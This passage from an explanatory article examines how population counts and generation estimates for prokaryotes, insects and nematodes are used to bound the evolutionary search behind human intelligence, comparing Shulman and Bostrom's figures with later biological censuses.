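# Counting evolution's experiments: how population sizes and generations are used to bound the search that produced intelligence

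## What the count is meant to show

Biological evolution produced human intelligence with a very large but limited number of organisms, on one planet, over about four billion years. Since the 1970s, several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have used this fact to judge how hard it would be to build a machine with human-level abilities. Evolution works without a plan, through mutation, a random change in an organism's hereditary material, and selection, the spread of variants whose carriers leave more surviving offspring. The amount of trial and error this process took to reach human intelligence is evidence of how hard the problem is, and a forecaster can try to estimate that amount by counting organisms and generations.

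Counting is one of several methods. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) also lists mathematical models of the "speed limits" on evolution and genomic measurements of how fast species have changed. The advantage of population counts is that, with some further assumptions, a forecaster can convert them into an amount of computing.

### The evolutionary argument

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an early version of this argument in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), in a passage that Shulman and Bostrom quote. He compared intelligence with flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people mastered it, and animals with brains showed the same for intelligence. He concluded that people could expect to match them "in short order". *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) added that the information-handling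 capacity of computers had been growing about ten million times faster than that of nervous systems did during human evolution.

The flight comparison shows that machine intelligence is possible. It gives much less support to the claim that it would arrive "in short order". *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a reply from the same year, doubted that the AI ideas of the day would suffice even with a billion times the processing power then available, a thousand times what Moravec thought necessary. The dispute was over whether the field lacked computing power or ideas. A count of evolution's organisms is relevant to that dispute only to the extent that a large enough blind search can substitute for ideas.

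In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers states the argument as two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and the second is that if evolution did so, people can produce AI before long. He concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, by "before long" he means within centuries, and by "defeaters" he means events such as disasters or a decision not to proceed. The second premise is supported by the fact that evolution had no intelligence or forethought, so people, who have both, should in principle be able to produce human-level intelligence much faster.

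Chalmers also notes that a critic could resist the argument by holding that evolution needed nonmechanical processes, a history too complex to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. He answers by inserting "mechanically and nonmiraculously" into both premises. This makes the conditional easier to accept, but a critic who believes in extraordinary luck can now deny that evolution produced intelligence in that way. The rewording clarifies the disagreement without settling it, and Chalmers claims only a prima facie case. He does not rest that case on computing power, because he thinks the main bottleneck for AI is finding the right algorithms and that hardware trends are a poor guide to when that will happen.

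### Two forms of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom point out that Chalmers's version leaves open whether engineers would copy evolution's method or use another one, and the two cases need different premises.

What they call the argument from problem difficulty makes no assumption about method. It runs as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes to produce.
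3. If it is non-hard for evolution, engineers will not find human-level machine intelligence extremely difficult.
4. If engineers do not find it extremely difficult, they will probably achieve it before too long.

The conclusion is that engineers will build human-level intelligence. "Non-hard" here means that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, so that most planets with life also develop human-level intelligence. If the problem is hard, workable designs are rare and evolution succeeds only by extraordinary luck, which Shulman and Bostrom imagine happening on one planet in 10^1000.

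They regard the first premise as well established and are willing to grant the fourth. The third is more awkward than it looks, because someone who accepts it needs a reason from outside the evolutionary argument, such as the record of AI research, to think that human engineers can do what evolution did. If that reason is strong enough, the evolutionary argument is superfluous, since we could then expect engineers to solve even problems that defeat blind search. So the argument is useful to readers with moderate confidence in engineers, but of little use to those with very high or very low confidence. It includes no count of organisms, and the resources that evolution used serve only as a loose sign that the problem was manageable.

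The count matters to the argument from evolutionary (or genetic) algorithms, which are computer programs that keep a population of candidate solutions, score each one with a test (the fitness function), and make altered copies of the best. This argument keeps the first two premises and replaces the others with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to recreate, on a human timescale, as much cumulative optimisation as natural selection carried out in the human past. If so, engineers could run the search again and obtain human-level intelligence without understanding it.

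The reason for counting is that the truth of the hardware claim depends on a number. Both arguments also assume that intelligence was not hard to evolve, which the count cannot establish.

### The three population figures

An engineer building AI need not repeat everything evolution did. Computers run on electricity, so their builders do not have to reinvent the chemistry by which cells obtain energy, although molecular evolution of that kind may account for a large part of all the selection that ever occurred. Shulman and Bostrom therefore consider the view that the insights relevant to AI lie in the structure of nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. On that view, they write, the number of relevant "experiments" is "drastically curtailed". They compare present-day populations of 4 to 6 × 10^30 prokaryotes (bacteria and other single cells without a nucleus), 10^19 insects,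 and fewer than 10^10 humans.

The number 10^19 is a one followed by nineteen zeros, and each step up in the exponent, called an order of magnitude, is a factor of ten. The count falls by a factor of about 5 × 10^11, or nearly twelve orders of magnitude, from prokaryotes to insects. Prokaryotes have no nervous systems, so if only nervous systems matter, they are excluded along with all the biochemical searching their lineages did. Insects remain because they are the most conspicuous mass of animals with brains. No insect is an ancestor of humans, and the figure only indicates how much life with brains there is.

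From insects to humans the count falls again by a factor of at least 10^9. Shulman and Bostrom add that human populations before agriculture were orders of magnitude smaller, fewer than 10^7, which makes the drop at least 10^12. They give no separate argument for this narrower count, but one is easy to reconstruct. If the hard part is whatever distinguishes a human brain from those of other animals, then the search for it took place in a few populations of large, slow-breeding animals, and insects contributed nothing to it. Choosing among the three figures therefore means deciding which part of evolution's work an engineer would have to redo, and the choice changes the answer by more than twenty orders of magnitude.

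All three are standing populations, the number of organisms alive at one moment. A search takes place over time, so cumulative births, the number of organisms born over a stated period, are a closer measure of it. This is roughly the standing population multiplied by the number of generations, where a generation is the average time between the birth of parents and the birth of their offspring. A population that stays at ten million and replaces itself every 25 years goes through 40,000 generations in a million years, which makes 4 × 10^11 births. The gap between the two quantities is widest for organisms that breed fast and have existed for a long time, so prokaryotes outnumber humans by a larger factor in cumulative births than in standing population.

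Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate from Eric Baum's book *What is Thought?* (2004) that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have existed on Earth. Baum used it to argue that evolution cannot have searched the space of possible genomes by brute force, an argument that depends on the upper end of the range. The lower end is smaller than the number of prokaryotes alive today, on the figures above, so it must be too low as a total for all life.

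Of the three figures, Shulman and Bostrom use only the one for insects in their final calculation, after converting it into neurons. The fitness function usually takes the most computation in an evolutionary algorithm, and testing a candidate for intelligence plausibly means simulating a brain as it develops and learns. The computation needed therefore depends on the number of neurons to be simulated. If all 10^19 insects had the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, there would be 10^24 insect neurons, and Shulman and Bostrom raise this to 10^25 to allow for other animals. They estimate that repeating a billion years of nervous-system evolution within one year would take 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second). The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10^16. They concluded that the hardware would remain out of reach even after another century of progress at the historical rate,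 unless a more efficient search greatly reduced the requirement.

Bostrom returned to the estimate in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and readers treated it as a statement about feasibility. In the online discussion that KatjaGrace (2014) opened with *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano summarised it as 10^30 to 10^40 FLOPS-years, where one FLOPS-year is one FLOP/s sustained for a year. He guessed that a successful project might be worth 500 billion dollars, enough to buy perhaps 10^20 FLOPS-years, which left a gap of 10 to 20 orders of magnitude. Another participant, leplen, objected that the estimate covered only the neurons and that computing power might not be the obstacle, because nobody knows which series of tests would lead a blind search towards general intelligence. The first part of the objection is half right, because Shulman and Bostrom's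 figure does leave out bodies and surroundings, but simulating brains is a large part of the computing needed to test a candidate. The second part is more serious, since a count of organisms doesn't show how to write the test.

### Three ways to read the result

A count of this kind could be read as an upper bound on the search needed to produce intelligence, a measure of the search evolution made, or a measure of how difficult intelligence is, but only the upper bound follows directly from the count.

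Suppose life on Earth carried out an amount of search R, in whatever unit. Human intelligence appeared, so R was enough on that occasion, and the minimum needed is at most R. This inference requires no theory of the brain, and it still holds if R includes search that didn't help. If half of the organisms contributed nothing, the true requirement is lower and R remains an upper bound. Shulman makes the same point in the slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* and adds that, if intelligent search brings a big speedup, the difficulty for engineers should be well below the evolutionary bound.

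Applying the bound to an engineering project requires two further assumptions. First, the count must include everything that engineers cannot get another way. A total for all organisms easily meets this condition but is too large to be of much use. A total for animals with nervous systems gives a tighter bound, but it holds only if engineers can bypass the evolution that came before nervous systems. Second, a trial on a computer must be worth at least as much as a trial in nature, where the physically realistic world did not have to be simulated.

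The remaining assumption concerns luck. Let p be the chance that a planet with Earth's resources produces human-level intelligence. Someone who repeated the whole process until it succeeded would need about R/p on average, or R/(p × e) if engineers can search e times more efficiently than nature. R is therefore a safe bound on what a project should expect to need only if p × e is at least one. Shulman and Bostrom say that, as far as anyone knows, the efficiency gain might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Gains that large would make up for a very low p, but not for one as low as 1 in 10^1000. Observers can only find themselves on a planet where evolution succeeded, so we cannot infer p from that success alone.

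The raw count is a poor measure of the search evolution actually made because it counts births rather than selection trials, which are new heritable variants exposed to selection. Many variants are repeats, including mutations that have been lethal every time, and much selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune defense against parasites. This excess is harmless for an upper bound, but an estimate of how much evolution explored has to exclude it.

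The count is an even weaker measure of how difficult the problem was. It may be large even though the problem was easy, because selection was not directed at it. Bigger brains use more energy and slow down maturation, and in many environments they gave no net advantage. The problem may also have been hard and the count small because Earth was lucky. Difficulty also depends on who is searching. Shulman gives the examples of fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which are relatively hard for evolution to create and relatively easy for a modern civilisation, and no one could have predicted this from a count of organisms.

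The calculation from organisms to a usable bound therefore has five steps, and the uncertainty in each multiplies that of the others:

1. Estimate how many organisms of the relevant kinds are alive at one time.
2. Decide how far back the relevant period goes, and multiply by the number of generations in it to obtain cumulative births.
3. Work out how many of those births amounted to selection trials.
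4. Convert the organisms or the trials into FLOP, which requires a decision about how much of each brain, body and environment to simulate.
5. Correct the total downwards for the inefficiency of natural selection and upwards for the possibility that Earth was lucky.

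## How many organisms are alive at one time

Biologists estimate how many bacteria, insects or worms are alive at one time by taking samples from each habitat, working out the average number of organisms per unit of volume or area, and multiplying that density by the size of the habitat. The sum over all habitats is the standing population. Most of the error comes from the sampling, because a few dozen cores of mud may have to represent an entire ocean floor.

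### A worked case in the open ocean

Shulman and Bostrom's figure of 4 to 6 × 10^30 prokaryotes comes from *Prokaryotes* (Whitman, Coleman and Wiebe, 1998), the first attempt to estimate the number directly. For aquatic habitats, the paper multiplies the volume of each habitat by its average cell density. The top 200 metres of the open ocean have a volume of 7.2 × 10^22 cubic centimetres and an average of about 5 × 10^5 prokaryotic cells per cubic centimetre, which gives 3.6 × 10^28 cells. The water below 200 metres has only a tenth of that density but 18 times the volume, so it adds 6.5 × 10^28. The top ten centimetres of mud on the ocean floor have a tiny volume but nearly a thousand times the cell density of surface water, and they add 1.7 × 10^28. The aquatic total is 1.2 × 10^29, with shelf seas, lakes and rivers contributing less than half a percent.

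A global census needs good estimates for a few very large habitats, but rough ones are enough for the rest. Whitman and colleagues estimated 2.9 × 10^24 cells in the stomachs of the world's cattle, 4 × 10^24 in polar sea ice and about 5 × 10^19 in the lowest three kilometres of air over land. The cattle and sea ice figures together are less than a hundredth of a percent of the ocean figure.

Ocean water is the best known of these habitats. In *The biomass distribution on Earth*, Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) took a census of all life by weight. In the supplement, they recalculated the number of ocean cells from three newer collections of measurements, one of them with almost 40,000 data points. The results were 1.7 × 10^29, 1.3 × 10^29 and 0.8 × 10^29, and their geometric mean of 1.2 × 10^29 matches the 1998 figure.

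### Prokaryotes in soil, under the seabed and under the land

The estimates for the other habitats have held up less well. Whitman and colleagues estimated that there were 2.6 × 10^29 cells in soil, 3.55 × 10^30 in sediment under the seabed and 0.25 to 2.5 × 10^30 deep underground on land. More than nine-tenths of their total was in the last two habitats, which are the hardest to sample.

Whitman and colleagues used two sets of densities for soil. For all the world's forests, they used about 4 × 10^7 cells per gram in the top metre, a figure from a detailed study of one type of conifer-forest soil. For all other soil, they used 2 × 10^9 per gram, from unpublished field studies of farmland. They therefore assigned a square metre of desert scrub as many cells as a square metre of cropland. This makes desert scrub the largest entry in the soil table, with a quarter of all soil prokaryotes, while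 all the forests together hold about one percent. Counts from the Negev desert were similar to those from cultivated land, which gives the desert figure some support, but this is weak evidence for a quarter of the total.

Later estimates for soil are lower. *Biodiversity restated*, a 2025 paper on the diversity of soil life, cites an estimate of 9.4 × 10^28 cells, a little over a third of the 1998 number. Bar-On and colleagues found a similar reduction by mass. They subtracted fungi from the total mass of soil microbes and got 8 billion tonnes of prokaryotic carbon, compared with 26 billion in Whitman and colleagues' estimate.

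The largest correction concerns the seabed. In 1998, with few cores to work with, Whitman and colleagues averaged the available cell counts at each depth, from 2.2 × 10^8 per cubic centimetre in the top ten metres to 4 × 10^6 at 300 metres, and applied the averages to sediment in all the world's oceans. They warned that most of the data came from the Pacific. So little organic carbon reaches the deep sediments that the cells could divide only once every thousand years or more, which was hard to reconcile with evidence that many of them were alive and active. One explanation Whitman and colleagues considered was that they had assigned too much carbon to each cell.

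The average was also unrepresentative. *Microbial activity in the marine deep biosphere* explains that the early cores came from carbon-rich sediment near land, where one would expect to find the most cells. When biologists later drilled in the middle of the Pacific, under water with very little life, they found cell concentrations several orders of magnitude lower.

Kallmeyer, Pockalny and colleagues (2012), in *Global distribution of microbial abundance and biomass in subseafloor sediment*, mapped how cell concentrations vary across the seafloor instead of using a single average. They collected counts from 57 sites and kept the 34 where the number of cells fell steadily with depth. At each site they fitted a curve of roughly the form b × z^(−m), where z is the depth in metres, b is the cell concentration one metre down and m describes how fast it falls. They then looked for ocean properties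 that predict b and m, and found that sediment accumulation rate and distance from land together explained 85 percent of the variation in b and 62 percent of the variation in m. Using global maps of both properties, they estimated the curve for every one-degree square of the ocean and added up the cells through the actual thickness of the sediment.

The result was 2.9 × 10^29 cells, a twelfth of the 1998 figure. A third of these cells are in the continental shelves, which cover about 7 percent of the ocean's area, and a tenth are in the nutrient-poor central regions, which cover 42 percent. When Kallmeyer and colleagues tested the estimate by resampling their data, the median was 3.3 × 10^29 and the one-standard-deviation range was 1.2 to 8.0 × 10^29. Even the upper end is less than a quarter of the 1998 figure. They dropped 23 irregular sites, which may have lowered the estimate somewhat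 because a few of those sites had layers unusually rich in organic matter, but this could hardly account for a twelvefold difference.

The estimate of carbon in seabed cells fell even more than the cell count, from 303 billion tonnes to 4.1 billion, a factor of more than 70. Most of the gap between this factor and the factor of twelve for the cell count comes from cell size. Kallmeyer and colleagues assumed about 14 femtograms of carbon per cell (a femtogram is 10^−15 grams) rather than 86. Only the factor of twelve matters for counting organisms.

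The sediment rests on volcanic rock full of cracks and water. According to *Subseafloor life and its biogeochemical impacts*, the habitable space in that rock is about as large as the space between the grains of the sediment. Microbes live in the rock, but their total number is unknown and no census includes them.

Underground on land the range is as wide as it was in 1998. Whitman and colleagues tried three methods:

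- They counted cells in loose sediments under coastal plains, which make up only a fifth of the terrestrial subsurface. This gave 2.5 × 10^29 as a minimum.
- They estimated how much pore space exists in the upper four kilometres of rock, assumed that cells fill 0.016 percent of it, and divided by the volume of one cell. This gave 2.2 × 10^30.
- They multiplied the density of cells in groundwater by the total volume of groundwater, which gave 1.5 × 10^27 free-floating cells. In the aquifers for which they had data only 0.058 percent of the cells float freely, and the others cling to rock and sediment, so they scaled the number up by about 1,700 to reach 2.5 × 10^30.

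The two high results agree, but each depends on a ratio measured in very few places. If 0.58 percent of the cells floated freely, the third method would give a total one-tenth as large. Bar-On and colleagues name this ratio of attached to free cells as a major source of uncertainty in their own census, whose estimate for all bacteria could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

Kallmeyer and colleagues kept the 1998 figures for water, soil and the terrestrial subsurface, substituted their own for the seabed, and obtained a world total of 0.9 to 3.2 × 10^30. In 2019 Flemming and Wuertz compiled the newer estimates in *Bacteria and archaea on Earth and their abundance in biofilms* and put 1.2 × 10^30 cells in the five largest habitats, with 4 × 10^29 of them deep under the seabed. That leaves 8 × 10^29 for the other four habitats, which include deep continental rock, so their figure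 for that rock must be below a third of the 1998 maximum. The best current total is therefore about 10^30, between a third and a fifth of the number that Shulman and Bostrom used. Their comparison still holds, since prokaryotes outnumber insects by a factor of at least 10^11 even at the lower total.

### Insects and other arthropods

Shulman and Bostrom took their figure of 10^19 insects from a 1952 publication by entomologist Curtis Sabrosky. Estimates based on soil samples alone can reach a similar size. Reducing Suffering's web page *Abundances of Soil Organisms* quotes a survey that found about 425 million small animals per acre. Of these, 294 million were mites, 119 million were springtails and 11 million were other arthropods (animals with jointed legs and an outer skeleton). If all of Earth's roughly 3.7 × 10^10 acres of land had the same density, they would hold 1.6 × 10^19 of these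 animals.

Sabrosky may not have calculated it this way, but the estimate depends heavily on which animals count as insects. Mites are relatives of spiders. Springtails are six-legged relatives of insects that zoologists used to class as insects and now usually place in a separate group. The survey implies 5 × 10^18 insects worldwide if springtails are counted and mites are not, and 4 × 10^17 if both are left out.

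*The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023), a much larger census, confirms the pattern with about 7,000 measurements from some 500 sites. Most came from soil and leaf litter, where researchers take a core or mark out a square, then sort the animals by hand or drive them out through a funnel. The team divided the land into biomes such as tropical forest, desert and cropland, averaged the densities within each biome, and multiplied each average by the biome's area. The averages range from about 200,000 animals per square metre in northern forests to about 1,000 in deserts.

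The new estimate is 1 × 10^19 soil arthropods, with a range of 0.5 to 2 × 10^19. This agrees with the figure Shulman and Bostrom used and is at the top of the range of 10^17 to 10^19 that the entomologist C. B. Williams estimated around 1960 from limited British data. But more than 95 percent of these animals are mites and springtails, and about two-thirds of those are mites. The remaining animals number at most 5 × 10^17 and include spiders, woodlice and millipedes as well as insects.

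Separate estimates for the most common social insects fit within this remainder. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that there are 5 × 10^16 ants, excluding those that live in trees. Whitman and colleagues used a figure of 2.4 × 10^17 termites to estimate the number of bacteria in termite guts. Together these come to about 3 × 10^17 insects. Insects that live above ground add biomass but few individuals, because they are much larger than mites and far less crowded. A fair estimate for insects in the modern sense is a few times 10^17, which makes 10^19 too high by a factor of about twenty or more.

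The total for all land arthropods is more reliable than its breakdown. Rosenberg and colleagues widened their statistical range by up to a factor of four to allow for errors that might run in the same direction across biomes, and regrouping the sites by region changed their estimate of total mass by only about 10 percent. Springtails are one of the largest components, and a separate study, *Globally invariant metabolism but density-diversity mismatch in springtails*, supports the arthropod census figure of 3 × 10^18 with its own estimate of about 2 × 10^18. The data are still biased toward rich countries and seasons when animals are plentiful, and they are sparse for mites and springtails in farmland, for deserts and for flying insects.

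Both the old and new figures also leave out marine arthropods, which are mostly crustaceans such as krill and the tiny copepods. In the census by Bar-On and colleagues, marine arthropods have about five times the mass of those on land. Crustaceans have nervous systems too, so a forecaster who wants to count all arthropods with brains would have to add them, and a count of soil animals can't be used to estimate how many there are.

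### Nematodes

Nematodes, or roundworms, are the most numerous animals. Most are too small to see without a microscope, and they all have neurons. Van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues (2019), in *Soil nematode abundance and functional group composition at a global scale*, used 6,759 soil samples to estimate that (4.4 ± 0.64) × 10^20 nematodes live in surface soils. That is 44 for every land arthropod.

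Their method resembles the one for the seabed more than the one for arthropods. They grouped the samples into 1,933 squares, each a kilometre across, and linked each square to 73 global maps of environmental conditions, as *A global database of soil nematode abundance and functional group composition* (2020) describes. They then used the relation between conditions and counts to predict the density where nobody had taken a sample. Van den Hoogen, Geisen and Crowther, in *Global soil nematode abundance under current and future climate scenarios*, put 38 percent of all soil nematodes in sub-Arctic regions, 24 percent in temperate regions and 21 percent in the tropics.

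The margin of about 15 percent looks remarkably small for a number of this kind, and it probably understates the real uncertainty. It reflects how well the model fits the samples, so it doesn't account for errors in places the samples don't represent. Braley and Wang (2024) point out in *Developing a database and analysis pipeline for soil nematode abundance* that the global database lacks a significant amount of tropical data, and they have begun to assemble decades of counts from Hawaii. Even if tropical soils had twice as many nematodes as the map predicts, the world total would rise by only about a fifth.

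The count's omissions matter more. It covers only surface soils, so it leaves out nematodes in deeper soil, lakes and the seabed. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who in 2020 estimated the computation performed by all nervous systems over evolution, used a range of 10^20 to 10^22 nematodes. Reducing Suffering's *How many wild animals are there* gives the same range, in a table that its author describes as amateur estimates. The soil figure lies towards the lower end of this range. The upper end is 23 times the soil figure, so defending it would require showing that the sea holds many times more nematodes than the land does, or that the soil count is badly wrong.

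The best-known count of animals with brains is a count of insects, which is strange given these numbers. Leaving out nematodes has little effect on Shulman and Bostrom's total for neurons, because each nematode has only about 300. All soil nematodes together have roughly 10^23 neurons, well within the 10^25 that Shulman and Bostrom allow.

Each nematode is an animal with a nervous system, and each birth is another occasion for mutation and selection to act on that system. If every such animal counts once, leaving out nematodes makes the total more than forty times too small, so it can't serve as an upper bound on the search. Selection on 300 neurons may explore very little that is relevant to intelligence, but anyone who excludes nematodes for that reason should ask whether to exclude mites too, which supply most of the 10^19 "insects".

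### Which errors exceed a factor of ten

The 1998 figure for the seabed was off by about a factor of twelve, and later sampling has corrected most of that error. The number of cells deep under the land remains uncertain by a factor of ten or more. The 10^19 figure is accurate to within about a factor of two for land arthropods, but it is about twenty times too high for insects alone and more than forty times too low for all land animals with neurons. The high end of the nematode range is more than ten times the only global measurement.

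Two of these errors come from what people called the animals they were counting, and no amount of extra sampling would remove them.

| Group | Best current figure | Range | Method | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prokaryotes | 1.2 × 10^30 (Flemming and Wuertz) | 0.9 to 3.2 × 10^30 (Kallmeyer and colleagues) | Cell density times volume or area, summed over large habitats | Cells attached to deep rock under land, uncertain by a factor of ten or more |
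| Prokaryotes under the seabed | 2.9 × 10^29 (Kallmeyer and colleagues) | 1.2 to 8.0 × 10^29 | Cores from 34 sites, extended by maps of sedimentation and distance from land | Few sites; volcanic rock below the sediment left out |
| Land arthropods | 1 × 10^19 (Rosenberg and colleagues) | 0.5 to 2 × 10^19 | Average density in each biome times its area | Samples from favourable seasons and rich countries |
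| Insects only | A few × 10^17 | Roughly 10^17 to 10^18 | Land arthropods minus mites, springtails and other non-insects | Scarce data on flying and tree-dwelling insects |
| Soil nematodes | 4.4 × 10^20 (Van den Hoogen and colleagues) | 3.8 to 5.0 × 10^20 in surface soil; 10^20 to 10^22 in Cotra's forecast | 6,759 samples, extended by 73 environmental maps | Sparse tropical samples; deeper soil and seabed left out, possibly a factor of ten or more |

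## Which organisms and how much time to include

To turn a standing population into a number of births, a forecaster needs a birth rate and a period:

cumulative births = standing population × births per individual per year × years

The simple product applies only when the population and the rate are constant. If either changed, the forecaster has to add up the births period by period.

The birth rate is the biggest problem. Multiplying a population by its number of generations, as in the earlier example of ten million people, counts only one birth per individual per generation and misses the young that die before they breed. The error is modest for people but can be enormous for animals that lay many eggs.

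Suppose a square metre of soil always holds 1,000 insects, of which 900 are larvae and 100 are adults that live for a year. Half the adults are female, and each female lays 200 eggs a year. Only 100 of the 10,000 insects born each year grow up to replace their parents, so a forecaster gets 10,000 births a year by counting eggs but 100 by counting new adults. A forecaster who multiplied all 1,000 insects by the average of 100 eggs per adult would wrongly get 100,000. The birth rate has to refer to the same animals as the census, so here it is ten births a year per insect counted.

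The gap is wider still in some fish. A large female cod can lay several million eggs in a year, but in a stable population, on average only two of the eggs a female lays in her lifetime survive to breed. Counting the eggs gives a safer upper bound on evolution's search, because each egg carries its own new mutations and selection can act on it. However, an embryo that dies before it has any neurons provides very little test of how to build a brain.

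### All cells since life began

For life as a whole, Whitman and colleagues estimated that the world's prokaryotes produce 1.7 × 10^30 new cells a year, which is the product of the formula's first two terms. At that rate, they would produce about 7 × 10^39 cells over four billion years.

The yearly figure comes from dividing the number of cells in each habitat by their turnover time, the time the population takes to replace itself. Turnover takes 6 to 25 days in the top 200 metres of the open ocean, about ten months in the water below, two and a half years in soil, and one or two thousand years underground and under the seabed.

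These differences reverse the ranking of the habitats. The subsurface accounts for more than nine-tenths of the cells in the 1998 census but only about 0.2 percent of new cells. Photosynthetic microbes near the ocean surface make up less than a tenth of a percent of the cells, but they replace themselves every day and a half and produce about 40 percent of new cells. The twelvefold error in the old seabed figure therefore has almost no effect on cumulative births. The turnover time in surface water matters far more, and it is uncertain by a factor of about four.

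Ignoring differences in turnover time can badly distort an estimate. *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (Yampolskiy 2018) quotes a calculation by Mahoney that assumes 10^31 cells each replicate about every 10^6 seconds, or twelve days. Over three billion years, this gives 10^48 DNA base-pair copying operations. At a million base pairs per cell, it implies 10^42 cell births, at least a hundred times too many by Whitman and colleagues' rate. Twelve days is a fair turnover time for the surface ocean, but most of the cells in Mahoney's total belong to populations underground that reproduce much more slowly.

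A 2023 estimate of the number of cells that have ever lived uses a different method, which its lead author, the earth scientist Peter Crockford, describes in *How much life has ever existed on Earth?* He and his colleagues started from primary production, the process by which plants and microbes turn carbon dioxide and other inorganic carbon into living matter. This process now takes up about 200 billion tonnes of carbon a year.

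For the distant past, the team compiled earlier estimates, many of them based on the oxygen in ancient salt deposits. Chemical reactions high in the atmosphere leave oxygen gas with slightly too little of the isotope oxygen-17, and photosynthesis dilutes this deficit by adding normal oxygen. Some of the gas ends up in sulfate, which can survive in rock for billions of years. Geologists can measure the deficit in the sulfate and combine it with an estimate of the carbon dioxide in the air at the time to estimate how much photosynthesis was happening when the sulfate formed.

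Adding up production over Earth's history gave 10^20 to 10^21 tonnes of carbon. Even the lower figure is about a hundred times all the carbon in the planet, so the same atoms must have passed through living things many times. The team then estimated how many cells a given amount of production supports today and applied this ratio to the past. Cells differ greatly in size, but single-celled microbes are so numerous that the rest hardly affect the count. The result was 10^39 to 10^40 cells over the history of life.

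The product calculated from Whitman and colleagues' rate falls inside this range. The agreement is encouraging, but the two calculations are only partly independent because both depend on how many cells the modern biosphere supports. Crockford and his colleagues also include a history of production, which the simple product lacks. But their ratio may fit the early Earth poorly, because there were no land plants then and microbes did all the production that they now share with plants.

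Baum's range of 10^30 to 10^40 creatures overlaps with these figures only at its upper end. The world's prokaryotes produce 10^30 cells, the lower end of his range, in about seven months.

### Nematodes and insects

These sources contain no comparable estimate for animals, so the birth rate has to be assumed. The laboratory worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* grows up in three or four days and lays about 300 eggs. Wild soil nematodes grow and reproduce more slowly, and more than a third of them are in sub-Arctic soil that is frozen for much of the year. Ten births a year for each nematode counted is a reasonable round figure. With 4.4 × 10^20 nematodes in the soil and 600 million years since the first nervous systems, the formula gives 2.6 × 10^30 births. The total would be 2.6 × 10^29 at one birth a year and 2.6 × 10^31 at 100.

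Insects are younger. The oldest insect fossils are about 410 million years old, and genetic comparisons put the group's origin closer to 480 million years ago, so 450 million years is a fair middle value. With about 3 × 10^17 insects in the strict sense and ten births a year for each, the total is 1.4 × 10^27 births. Ten is probably too high, because most of these insects are ants and termites, whose workers can live for months or years. Shulman and Bostrom's figure of 10^19 "insects", most of which are really mites and springtails, gives 4.5 × 10^28 births at the same rate over the same period.

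| What is counted | Number alive | Births per individual per year | Years | Cumulative births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prokaryotes | 4 to 6 × 10^30 (1998 census) | Varies by habitat; 1.7 × 10^30 births a year in all | 4 billion | 7 × 10^39 |
| Soil nematodes | 4.4 × 10^20 | 10 (assumed) | 600 million | 3 × 10^30 |
| Land arthropods | 1 × 10^19 | 10 (assumed) | 450 million | 5 × 10^28 |
| Insects only | 3 × 10^17 | 10 (assumed) | 450 million | 1 × 10^27 |

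Counting only nematodes instead of all cells lowers the total by a factor of more than two billion, and counting only insects lowers it by another factor of about 2,000. The unknown birth rates might change either animal figure by a factor of ten or so, which is too little to make up for these differences.

### The case for starting with nervous systems

Shulman and Bostrom credit the AI researcher Shane Legg with arguing in 2008 for counting only the time since the first nervous systems. Legg accepted that evolution's full computing resources were far out of reach, but he saw the late appearance of nervous systems as a reason to think people could repeat the relevant progress in much less time and with far fewer resources. Much of the earlier period went into the evolution of multicellular bodies from simple cells, and a programmer can supply a simulated body ready-made.

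Almost all of the reduction comes from excluding organisms without neurons, including the bacteria that have lived alongside animals. Legg's point about time accounts for little of it, since cutting four billion years to one billion reduces a count of cells only by a factor of four.

Baum objected that evolution had done work relevant to AI well before there were brains. He thought the organisation of the genome was a valuable way of representing candidate designs. An evolutionary algorithm works better if small changes to the description of a design tend to produce useful changes in the design. If genomes evolved to have this property, animals inherited a much better search method than the one life started with. A programmer who starts at the first nervous system with a crude representation would leave out that improvement.

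Computer experiments give the objection some support. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (Hannun 2021) distinguishes direct encodings, which list each part of a design separately, from indirect encodings, which contain instructions for growing the design. All organisms use indirect encodings. In early experiments with artificial neural networks, indirect encodings solved harder problems than direct ones, and much faster.

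Hannun nevertheless favours a late start. He compares possible starting points by adding the complexity of the most advanced organism alive at the time, which the programmer would have to build by hand, to the time evolution then took to reach human intelligence, which the computer would have to repeat. An earlier start leaves less to build but more evolution to repeat. His rough curve of complexity against time bends about 3.5 billion years after Earth formed, or roughly a billion years ago, when large multicellular organisms appeared. He therefore suggests starting with a digital equivalent of those organisms.

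He acknowledges that the curve reflects his own judgement. The best starting point depends on how much complexity one treats as equal to a million years of evolution. His proposal still helps in judging Baum's objection, because he recognises that evolution already had several key components of its method by the time multicellular life arose. He would give the program first versions of these components and let it improve them as it ran. He guesses that the ability to adapt them matters more than discovering them from nothing.

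So the objection depends on whether engineers can copy the genome organisation that evolved early in life's history. If they can, they can start the count after it evolved and take it as given, just as they do electricity. Otherwise, they have to include the single-celled organisms in which it evolved, and there is no easy way to include only some of them.

Suppose the count starts with the first cells that had a nucleus, perhaps 1.7 billion years ago. More than 10^27 single-celled organisms with nuclei are alive today. At ten births a year each, a cautious rate for microbes, the formula gives about 2 × 10^37 births. This total leaves out all bacteria and more than half of the history of life, yet it exceeds the nematode total by nearly seven orders of magnitude. Under Baum's objection, a count can still start with nervous systems, but only if engineers have a good representation to start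 from.

### How old nervous systems are

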